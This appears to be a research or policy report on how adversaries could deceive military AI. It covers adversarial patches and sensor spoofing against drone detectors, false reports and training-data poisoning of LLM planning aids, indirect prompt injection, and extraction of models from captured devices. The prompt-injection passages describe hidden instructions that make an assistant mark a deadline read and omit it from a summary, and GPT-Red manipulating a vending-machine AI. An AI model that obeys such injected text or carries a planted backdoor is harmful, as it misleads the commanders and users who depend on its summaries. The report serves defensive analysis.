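If a detector gets one frame in 100 right, a computer that analyses 30 frames a second produces a correct result about every 3.3 seconds. A small computer may not keep up with that rate. If it analyses two frames a second, it produces a correct result about every 50 seconds. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 37 metres in 3.3 seconds and more than half a kilometre in 50 seconds.

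Both figures are based on the assumption that errors in successive frames are independent, as RAND acknowledges in a note to its report. In real video, the drone hardly moves and the light stays the same in the thirtieth of a second between two frames, so the model receives almost the same picture in both. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

Over a ten-second flight past the vehicle, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one correct detection is 95 per cent at 30 frames a second and 18 per cent at two. If the patch instead works or fails for the whole flight, the chance is 1 per cent at any frame rate. Real video falls between these two cases.

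The model-car photographs may show this kind of clustering. Shrestha and colleagues found that the decal lowered the detector's confidence by 0.15 in one of seven poses and by about 0.01 or less in the other six. A drone hovering in the wrong place could therefore miss a vehicle for as long as the drone stays there. Moving to a new angle would help more than taking more frames from the same angle.

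Repeated frames help an enemy who uses decoys, because a decoy may need to work in only one frame, while a patch meant to hide a vehicle must work in nearly every frame. If a pattern creates a false target in just 1 per cent of frames and each detection raises an alarm, the operator gets an alarm every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. Software can require several matching frames before it raises an alarm, but this may also filter out the rare correct detections of a vehicle with a patch.

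RAND did not test decoys, but it warned that false alarms could take up reviewers' time until they stopped trusting the system, though each decoy they recognised would also give engineers an example for retraining. Since the Jeep patches produced false detections in close-up photographs, decoys may be the more practical use of such patterns near the front.

### Heat and laser light

Many drones carry both a colour camera and a thermal camera. A printed patch that misleads the colour camera may not show up in a thermal image, so the thermal camera can catch what the colour camera misses. Researchers have begun to design patches that fool both.

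*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed pattern that creates a second pattern in thermal images, because dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones. Three of the team's members work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The team printed the pattern on a foam board 1.2 metres wide, placed it on a vehicle's roof, and reports that it worked in tests with real drones across different scenes and distances. However, their equation for surface temperature implies that every colour settles at air temperature without sunlight, so the thermal pattern should fade after dark, when troops rely most on thermal cameras.

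*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by combining materials that radiate different amounts of heat at the same temperature. By the paper's figures, a ceramic tile radiates about six times as much as polished aluminium. In simulation, the patches succeeded against 64 to 82 per cent of vehicles in one set of drone images, depending on the detector. Success fell to between 36 and 63 per cent when a patch was tried on a detector it was not designed for. The researchers have not yet shown that the patches work on a real vehicle.

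Ground robots may also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes how an attacker can record the pulses, wait briefly and fire copies back. A delay of 100 nanoseconds makes a surface appear 15 metres further away. With enough false points, the attacker can make a nonexistent object appear or hide a real one.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines lidar spoofing with attacks on cameras, which can include infrared laser patterns invisible to people. The aim is to make both sensors detect the same false object. The research concerns self-driving cars, but army robots with similar sensors could share the weakness. The attacker would have to keep a laser aimed at a moving robot, probably within sight of the soldiers using it.

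### Checking one sensor against another

These attacks are very hard to detect from one model's input alone, as Kott and Stump (2019) warned in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*. One of the two cross-checks RAND suggests is to run each image through the model at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size may fail at another. The 89.5 per cent example supports this, but attackers now routinely train patches to work across a range of sizes, so the defence may be weaker than it was in 2022.

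Sensor fusion, which combines the results of different sensors, can make deception harder. If a printed patch hides a vehicle from a colour camera 70 per cent of the time and from a thermal camera 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the vehicle escapes both only 49 per cent of the time. A patch designed for both cameras can raise that figure towards 70. Pairing a camera with radar should be safer, because a printed pattern has little effect on a radar echo.

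The rule for combining sensor results also affects how easily a system can be deceived. A system that reports anything either sensor detects is harder to hide from but easier to flood with decoys. A system that requires both sensors to agree has the opposite problem. Giving one sensor priority can eliminate the benefit of using two. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes how lidar spoofing can cause a car to miss an object and crash when lidar dominates the combined result.

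Sensor fusion can fail even without an adversary. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. RAND recommends that systems keep tracking an object even when its label changes. A tracker built this way could also make better use of the few frames that are still classified correctly when an adversarial patch is present.

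All of this uses computing power. Suppose a drone can run its detection model 30 times a second. Checking colour and thermal images at three sizes each takes six runs per frame, so the drone can analyse only five frames a second. On RAND's assumption of independent errors, the extra checks help only if they cut the patch's success rate from 99 per cent to below 94 per cent. At 94 per cent, the drone gets an average of 0.3 frames right each second, the same as without the checks.

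Extra sensors also add weight and drain the battery. Jain, Trepagnier and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026) faced a similar constraint when they used AI to remove interference from tactical radio signals. In *Applied AI-Enhanced RF Interference Rejection*, they assumed a single receiving channel because size, weight and power were limited, which ruled out methods that use several antennas to separate signals by direction.

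Some checks need no new sensor. Woo and Lee suggest looking for unusual changes between successive frames, such as a vehicle that vanishes from open ground. This would catch a patch that works intermittently but not one that works throughout. A different viewpoint may help more. Against the segmentation model in the table of heights, the patch's success rate fell from 29 per cent with the camera almost directly overhead to zero with it more than 60 degrees from vertical. A second drone could provide that view if the two can exchange data, and a unit with only one drone could fly it round to the side.

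## Misleading planning aids and the people who check them

A detection that passes these checks enters the data layer as a short record. The software that merges reports and recommends action receives that record but not the video behind it. An enemy can mislead this software by sending it false reports in the right format, corrupting the data it was trained on or consults, or hiding instructions in a document it reads.

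### COA-GPT

The US Army Research Laboratory has built COA-GPT, a planning aid that uses a large language model to draft courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A planner enters the mission, the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units, and the program adds extracts from doctrine. Within seconds the model returns a plan that gives every friendly unit one command. The planner can ask for changes in plain English before the commander approves the plan.

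Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. An armoured task force had to cross a wadi (a dry riverbed) and destroy the enemy on the far side. For each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and played each one ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert, but the system lost more friendly units than the expert did. The researchers suspect this was because each unit followed its first command for the whole battle, while the expert could give new orders throughout.

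The input format matters more for security than the score does. For each enemy unit, the model received an identification number, a type, a side and a position. The format had no place for who had reported the unit, when, or how sure they were, so a tank that a scout saw ten minutes ago would have looked the same as an invented one. The model also had to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, so even a plan based on false positions would have come with a justification.

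The laboratory tried a later version at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes this version as an experimental platform that leaders at several echelons can direct by drawing on a shared map. Three months earlier, the 101st Airborne's brigade had declined to give its language models the same job. Researchers can swap the platform's components, so it may handle sources differently from the 2024 version.

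### Small changes to the whole map

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024), a team from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, attacked a different kind of planner on the same wadi map. They trained software agents by reinforcement learning. Each agent played more than 100,000 simulated battles and came to favour the choices that earned points. At every step, an agent received a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and 287 other values, such as the health of each unit, then chose where to send its tanks, infantry, scouts, mortars and aircraft.

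The simulated attacker, which had full knowledge of the model, intercepted this information on its way to the agent and altered it with the simple gradient method described earlier for images. The team tried two training methods on two maps and ran 100 battles at each attack strength. In three of the four combinations, even small changes sharply reduced the agent's score.

On the wadi map, the team closely examined the attack strength it considered the best compromise between damage and concealment. The agent's aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with 2 per cent of their health on average, while the enemy's kept 77 per cent. The agent sent troops where there was no enemy. On the second map, where the agent had to defend a base, its forces retreated to the edge of the map. The agent's losses barely rose, but far more of the enemy survived.

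The attack failed in the fourth combination, against an agent that had learned the wadi battle badly. The team then trained another agent only partway, and it resisted the attack in much the same way. Both agents commanded poorly, and they were hard to mislead because their choices hardly depended on small differences in their inputs.

The attacker in this experiment needed a copy of the model and the ability to rewrite its inputs throughout a battle. RAND's objection to digital attacks on images applies here too, since an enemy with that much access could just delete a tank company from the map. Tiny changes are also less useful against a planner that reads positions as text. Moving a unit by 50 metres would rarely alter a brigade's plan, and moving it by five kilometres is an ordinary false report. A person supervising the agent might miss the altered map but notice the strange orders,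 because units often moved back and forth around one spot when the agent was under attack.

### One sighting becomes three

False reports require much less skill. In an invented example, a soldier looking across a valley at dusk mistakes three inflatable decoys for tanks. They are near a northern ford, two kilometres away. The soldier enters the sighting on a company tablet.

| Stage | What happens to the report | What could stop the error |
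|---|---|---|
| Company tablet | The soldier thinks they are "probably" tanks, but the form records three tanks, a place and a time | A field for how the soldier saw them and how sure the soldier is |
| Data layer | The intelligence and artillery applications each save a copy under a new number | A label that ties each copy to the original report |
| Language model's summary | The model finds three records and writes that several reports place armour at the ford | A rule that counts original sources instead of records |
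| Brigade plan | The planning aid recommends moving the reserve north | A second look at the ford before the reserve moves |
| Order to the battalions | The company reads that there is armour at the ford and takes this as confirmation | A note in the order that the company's own report is the only source |

Before any report arrives, the brigade's intelligence officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of tanks at the ford. A report of tanks is four times as likely if they are there as if they are not. One report should therefore raise the officer's estimate to 50 per cent, and three independent reports to 94 per cent. The officer has one report and two copies of it, so the estimate should still be 50 per cent, but the phrase "several reports" pushes the officer towards 94.

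A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. It would remove the double counting if the language model received the labels and kept them in its summary. But, like encryption, it cannot show that a report is true, because a false sighting typed into a captured tablet would carry a correct label. Access controls in NGC2 would not have helped here either, because the soldier was authorized to enter the report.

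The second look is therefore the stronger check, especially if it comes from a sensor with a different weakness. A thermal camera might show that the tanks' engines were cold. Nearby nodes could also vote on whether to accept the report, if they had a working link and a view of the ford.

With a fast planner, staff can also remove one enemy unit from the list, request a new plan and see whether the recommendation changes. The wadi scenario had 17 enemy units, so testing each would take 17 extra plans, or a few minutes at COA-GPT's speed. If the new plan no longer moves the reserve when the tanks at the ford are left out, the original plan depends on that sighting and someone should verify it. Language models can produce different plans from the same input, so staff would have to run each version more than once. They would also have to remove all copies of the sighting together, which again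 requires provenance labels.

### Poisoned records and training data

A false report can also do harm long after it arrives. Many chatbots search a store of documents for material relevant to the user's question and pass the best matches to the language model. One false document may be enough to change the answer if the search ranks it highly for that question. Once staff find and delete the document, the answers recover.

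Training data is harder to clean, because deleting a document does not remove what the model has already learned from it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). The team planted a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger phrase.

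About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the models tested, whatever their size. If success had depended on the percentage of training documents that were poisoned, the largest training set would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. In the main tests, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which a staff officer would notice at once. A backdoor that subtly changed a recommendation would be more useful to an enemy, and it might need a different number of documents.

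This kind of poisoning threatens a platoon no more than a corps headquarters if both use the same base model, because both inherit the same backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, and the Army would like soldiers to be able to do this at the edge. If an army fine-tuned a model on the 101st Airborne brigade's 25,000 spot reports from ten days, and 250 poisoned ones were again enough, the enemy would need to plant 25 a day, or one report in every hundred. Pooling a whole division's reports would not weaken the attack, because the enemy would still need to plant only about the same number.

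The enemy would also have to present the trigger to the model at the right moment, and the poisoned reports would have to get through any selection before training. An army can make this harder by keeping new reports out of training until someone has compared them with what later turned out to be true.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the model's training. A language model receives the user's request and the material it must work on as a single sequence of text. Developers train it to obey the request and treat the rest as information, but the model can confuse the two.

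An intelligence section cannot refuse documents from strangers the way a finance office can refuse their attachments, because reading what the enemy wrote is part of its job. Captured papers and intercepted messages reach the model as text once a scanner or translator has processed them. Feeds from allied forces are a subtler route for injected text. If an enemy has got into an ally's network, the text arrives from a source the staff have good reason to trust.

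*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 civilian scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a marketing message contained hidden instructions to mark a note about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The same attack on an assistant that summarizes spot reports could hide a warning from a brigade.

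Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could read the conversation up to that point. An enemy would have to find out both, which is why Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the averages also include clumsy attempts. When Gray Swan used only very strong attacks on Opus 4.5, they succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

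That rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7 per cent chance, 100 attempts would have produced at least one success 99 per cent of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. An enemy who leaves one document in a bunker gets one attempt and may never learn the result, but leaving a hundred different documents along a line of retreat gives many more attempts.

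Newer models resist better, though unevenly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which the attacker had 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
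| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that changes its approach until something works. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are typed straight to the model. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can resist nearly all the attacks it trained on and still be vulnerable to others.

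GPT-Red also shows how an attacker can rehearse. It succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios it tried against the older GPT-5.1. In another test, it practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one, cutting the price of an item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An enemy with a copy of an army's planning model could practise in the same way before leaving a document for soldiers to find.

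These results are for models that run in data centres, but forward units may have to use smaller ones. Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack, so an army would need to test the exact model it intends to field. In The Decoder's figures for attacks through web browsers, 0.93 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.7 per cent against the more capable Opus 5.

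### Limiting what the model can do

Developers can also surround the model with one layer of software that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. In the browser tests, adding both layers to Opus 5 reduced the attackers' success rate from 3.7 per cent to zero across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

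For a planning aid, the second layer might prevent the model that reads captured documents from sending orders, deleting reports or changing the map. An injected instruction to cancel a fire mission would then have no effect. Splitting the work between two models would also help. One could extract names, places and dates from the documents into a fixed form, and the other could plan from that form without reading the documents.

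Restricting a model's actions and output format does little to prevent false or missing information. A model that can only write summaries can still leave out a minefield without taking any forbidden action. If the model fills in a fixed form, an injected instruction could still make it put a false grid reference in the right box. To catch these errors, someone has to compare the output with the original document or with the ground.

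### How well do people catch errors?

The first obstacle to checking reports is time. At 100 spot reports an hour, spending two minutes on each would require more than three people on duty at all times, or ten people across three shifts. One officer with half an hour free in every hour could check 15 reports. If the officer chose them at random, there would be an 85 per cent chance of missing any particular false report. Checking only the reports the plan depends on is far more efficient, but the officer first has to know which ones those are.

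Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too heavily, but those who knew more were less prone to this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the first study.

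Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then usually offered an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers had arranged for some of this advice to be wrong. The results below cover advice from the AI on the easier images, where a careful participant could work out the right answer:

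| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging human review, because the first also counts trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong answer to accept. At 8.3 per cent, a cadet would accept about one wrong answer in twelve. Human review is therefore a valuable filter, but an enemy who can keep trying will sometimes get through.

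The third row does not clearly show that both groups often rejected good advice, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret it. If the AI was right in half of the trials, the cadets kept their first answer in about 89 per cent of the trials where it was right. But they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so many of them had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

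A planning aid's output would probably be harder to check than the aircraft in the experiment. The cadets looked at the evidence and committed to an answer before receiving advice. A staff officer reading a summary of 100 reports usually gets the model's answer first and may never look at the evidence. Headquarters could adopt the cadets' better sequence by having officers write down where they expect the enemy to attack before they open the model's assessment. The experiment did not test whether people notice when the AI omits something, such as a hidden vehicle or a minefield.

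Trust in a good system can help an attacker. Across AI and human advisers combined, the cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. That is sensible as long as the adviser is sound. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review finding that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. An enemy might therefore do best to leave a reliable planning aid alone until the day of an attack.

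People can also override a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. If soldiers learn to distrust every output, an enemy gains much of what it would gain from a successful attack on the system.

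At a closed workshop in Washington, policy and academic experts ranked people as the most vulnerable part of military AI. The ranking seems to weigh against relying on human review, though it is a collective judgement and is not based on measurement. Kunertova lists four human weaknesses: personalised phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), cognitive bias, and the loss of skills as machines take over tasks. Phishing and social engineering are ways into a system and have little bearing on how well a person would judge its output. Cognitive bias and skill loss do weaken review; for example, a planner who has not built a plan by hand for a year may no longer recognise a bad one.

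Kunertova also warns that time pressure makes people rely on outputs that may be compromised, and that an enemy can flood a system with data that fits no pattern. Besides disrupting the model, flooding would use up reviewers' time, as false alarms from decoys do.

### The view from the ground

US doctrine gives soldiers on the ground some room to act on what they see. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. If the brigade's purpose is to stop the enemy crossing the river, a company that finds the northern ford empty can report this and prepare to move without waiting for a new plan.

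The wadi simulation gives some indirect support for this freedom. The human expert, who could adjust orders throughout the battle, lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones. Neither side received false reports, so the result shows only that a fixed plan leads to worse results when events depart from it, which would happen sooner if the plan were built on false reports.

Mission command works poorly as a check in some conditions. The decoys at the ford fooled a soldier who was looking at them, so the correction would have to come from someone closer or with a better sensor. By the time a patrol reached the ford, the reserve might be an hour's drive from where the brigade needed it. A detailed AI plan can also remove the subordinates' freedom that the check depends on. The 2024 version of COA-GPT gave every unit a specific command, and a company that receives only coordinates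 and a target has little basis for deciding when to depart from them.

Soldiers can catch a planning error more easily when the order states what the plan assumes. An order to "move to the northern ford" gives a company nothing to question. If the order adds "to block the three tanks reported there at dusk," every soldier who can see the ford knows what the plan assumes and what to report if it is wrong.

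## What an enemy gains by capturing a device

An order that states its assumptions helps a company spot a mistake, but an enemy that captures the tablet holding it also learns more. In the example of the ford, the enemy would learn that its decoys had worked and where the reserve was going.

A captured tablet, vehicle computer or drone can give an enemy four things, which lose value at different speeds. The times below are rough estimates, since much depends on how the army responds.

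| Gain | What the enemy can do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| A live session, if the device is still logged in | Watch the shared map and send reports in the unit's name | Minutes or hours, until the device locks or headquarters cancels its access |
| Stored data and credentials | Find units on saved maps, read orders and log in elsewhere | Hours or days for positions; until someone changes them for passwords and keys |
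| The AI model | Learn what it recognises and rehearse ways to deceive it | Weeks or months, until the army replaces it on every device |
| Knowledge of how the unit works | Predict how the unit reports, plans and reacts | Months or longer, because soldiers have to change their habits |

Few devices give an enemy all four. A tablet that sends its questions to a model on a server does not contain the model, and a drone without a radio has no session to take over.

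### Tablets and phones

The best-documented case is Sandworm's campaign against Ukrainian tablets in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, concluded that the enemy had captured tablets on the battlefield, aiming to spread malware and to use their existing access to enter the army's system for exchanging combat data. It found nearly ten samples of malware.

The *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, by the US cyber security agency CISA and partners in four allied countries, describes one family of this malware. The malware copied messages, contacts, locations, passwords and encryption keys, along with files from Ukrainian military apps. It also searched the local network for other devices and opened a hidden route for remote control.

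The malware ran each collection task once as soon as it started. It then looked for new configuration files every ten minutes, gathered other files about once a day and scanned for neighbouring devices every two days. If headquarters had cancelled a lost tablet's access within an hour, that might have kept the enemy out of the network, but much of what the tablet stored would already have been taken.

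To survive a restart, the malware had to replace part of the tablet's operating system. It could not do this by itself, so whoever installed it already had deep control of the device. This fits the SBU's account of captured tablets, although remote attackers sometimes gain the same control. The SBU describes the samples as tools for extracting information, so the case is good evidence of spying through captured devices but not of manipulating an AI system.

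A session on a messaging account can outlast the device. Signal lets users link a second device, such as a laptop, which then receives new messages alongside the phone. Black (2025), in *Signals of Trouble*, a report for Google, describes how Sandworm worked to help Russian troops link the accounts on captured phones to its own computers. Black explains in the article for RUSI that Signal does not route these messages through the phone, so the link keeps working even after the phone is destroyed. To end the access, someone has to remove the linked device or take the lost soldier's account out of the group. Black warns that no central software watches for new links, so a compromise can go unnoticed for a long time.

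It is less clear how often troops at the front do this. Google's researchers found a Russian-language website with instructions for pairing accounts, but Black told Computer Weekly that it was an "extrapolation" to say the site had been supplied to Russian forces. Google has also described a long-running Sandworm campaign that helped ground forces take messages from captured phones and search those messages for targets.

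Giving instructions to troops makes sense because positions go out of date quickly. Suppose each unit on a saved map has a one-in-four chance of moving in every six-hour period. After a day, about a third of the units would still be where the map shows them, and after three days only about 3 per cent would be. An enemy that sent the tablet to a distant laboratory for three days could still use any unchanged passwords but would learn little from the map. Black thinks some Russian cyber units have probably moved closer to the front for this reason.

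### Computers from fallen drones

Attack drones carry AI models into enemy territory and, if the attack goes as planned, destroy them on impact. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone that came down in the Kherson region under Ukrainian jamming before it had locked on to a target, so the Ukrainian unit could take its guidance system apart. Jamming can therefore let an army capture an enemy's model as well as stop an attack.

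Examinations published in 2025 mostly identified parts. Ukraine's military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI, in the Russian V2U attack drone, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025). The drone had only one satellite navigation module, so the examiners assumed it navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports the same type of computer and an infrared camera in a Shahed drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025.

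It is hard to tell from parts alone what a drone can do. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, partly because the drones examined lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them. But Ukrainska Pravda describes a modem that would let a pilot steer the drone over a mobile phone network. Russia may have built more than one version. When Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson in a new cruise missile in August 2026, it said only that the part "may indicate" AI, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*.

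The Molniya drones that Russia sent against the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 revealed much more. On 6 July, one of them killed three civilians near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's Jetson computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone used for navigation, and they said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that intact test drones were also unencrypted.

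Capturing one of the drones gave Ukraine the model's list of targets and, through the terrain images, some idea of where Russia meant to fly. It gave Ukraine no way into a Russian network, because the drones had no antenna for contact with an operator.

The drones could recognise propane tanks, among other objects. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around such tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware does not link the sheeting to the captured code or report how well it works. Still, the example shows why an enemy may not need to calculate a pattern from a stolen model, since defenders who know which objects a drone can recognise can disguise those first.

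### What the model adds to an attack

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten categories such as ships and frogs. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times with the simple gradient method, giving the attacker different information each time. An attacker without the model had to train a substitute, calculate changes that fooled the substitute and try them on the real classifier.

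| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the data nor the design (black-box) | 18% | 55 |
| The training data | 16% | 57 |
| The design | 15% | 58 |
| The training data and the design | 10% | 63 |
| The complete model (white-box) | 8% | 65 |

The design is the arrangement of the model's layers. The real classifier had 64 hidden layers, and the attacker who had the data but not the design guessed 32.

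The white-box attack, which used the complete model, lowered the classifier's performance by only ten points more than the black-box attack did. For an attacker who already had the data and the design, the parameters added just two points. In this toy setting, preventing capture would have done little to protect the classifier, because an attack that needed no capture already worked. RAND considered both the black-box and white-box results bad enough to disrupt operations.

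A ten-point difference in error rate can matter more to an attacker who has to succeed repeatedly. If an enemy wants the model to misread all ten vehicles in a convoy, and each error is independent, the chance of success at RAND's error rates is 14 per cent for the black-box attacker and 43 per cent for the white-box one. The experiment also had little room to show a larger difference, since random guessing among ten categories would give 10 per cent accuracy.

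RAND's attacker could change every pixel, but a real enemy with a printed patch controls only part of the scene. Knowing the exact model may therefore help such an enemy more. The simulated patches for colour and thermal cameras did noticeably worse against detectors they were not designed for.

An enemy may also find it harder to train a good substitute for a military model, because the army keeps the training pictures secret. RAND imitated this by blurring the black-box attacker's training pictures, which raised the classifier's accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 per cent. Secrecy may help more in practice, because blurred pictures of the same kinds of object are probably closer to the originals than anything an enemy could find to replace secret infrared images of its own tanks.

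An enemy may know much about the model before it captures a device. CSIS reports that Russian developers build on openly available models such as Llama and Qwen instead of training large models from scratch. Anyone can download and study those models. If an army fine-tuned a public model for its staff, an enemy could study the base model in the same way.

Capturing a device also lets an enemy test camouflage before using it, an advantage RAND did not measure. With a working copy of the detector, the enemy can try nets, paint and mud indoors and keep whatever works, rather than having to watch which vehicles the drones ignore. It can do this without understanding the model's parameters.

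RAND warns that results will vary by case and recommends that the US Department of Defense repeat the experiment on the models it uses. Until armies do so, the ten-point difference is a reason to doubt that stealing a model always makes an attack much more effective, but it does not estimate how much an enemy would gain from capturing a military model.

### Getting a model out of a locked device

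Ukrainian experts could read the Molniya's files because they were not encrypted. Encryption would have made this harder, but a device has to decrypt its model to run it. Encryption also does not stop an enemy from copying a model by watching what it reacts to, as noted in a Modern War Institute article. This works with any captured drone that still switches on and marks targets.

An enemy may also be able to recover a model by taking physical measurements of the device. A processor's power use and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels, and researchers have used them to recover models from progressively more powerful hardware. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes successes on three microcontrollers, the simple chips that run appliances and sensors.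 *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) covers attacks on a commercial reconfigurable chip that aimed to recover a model's design, parameters and inputs, and notes that counting a model's layers is harder on hardware that does many calculations at once.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered parameters from a model running on a Jetson Orin Nano, which is in the same family as the computers in the Russian drones. They worked in a laboratory with sensitive equipment right beside the chip, and they knew the model's inputs. The model was a test network with two layers of 32 small filters each.

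An enemy with a captured drone could meet some of these conditions by opening the case and choosing what the camera saw. However, a practical detector may have millions of parameters. The team also detected signals through glass, 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card running a language model. This part of the work was exploratory, and detecting a signal falls far short of recovering a whole language model.

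Developers often adapt a public model by changing only a small set of its parameters. Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker who has the public version needs only the changed parameters. If soldiers fine-tune models at the edge, as the US Army hopes they will, the secret part of those models may be small.

Even partial recovery of a model can help an enemy evade it. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered details of a network from a graphics processor's magnetic signals and used them to improve attacks calculated on a substitute network. In RAND's experiment, knowing only the design added three points compared with knowing nothing.

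*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers attacks that recover users' prompts and a language model's answers. These attacks work only while the model is processing the text, so they threaten a tablet still in use more than one the enemy has carried away. Taking such measurements from a captured device is worthwhile only when easier methods fail, and the Molniya's owners had left an easier method open.

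### Protection and its costs

Encrypted storage makes saved maps, messages and models unreadable without a key. It adds little work for a modern processor, but protects a device only while it is locked or switched off. An enemy may capture a tablet that a soldier was using seconds earlier and find it still unlocked. An automatic lock limits the time it stays unlocked to minutes. Black recommends a long password of letters, numbers and symbols, which is slow to type in gloves, so designers also need to consider how soldiers log in.

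If the encryption key is in the same storage as the data, an enemy who copies the storage gets both. Designers can instead keep the key in a security chip that uses it without releasing it, so that copying the storage yields only encrypted data. This makes repairs harder, because a technician cannot read a broken tablet's storage by moving it to a working one.

Drones are harder to protect because nobody is on board to type a password. A drone that can start by itself has to carry everything it needs to unlock its model, so it will unlock the model for whoever switches it on. The crew could instead load the key just before launch into memory that goes blank when the power fails, but a brief electrical fault in flight would then leave the drone without its model.

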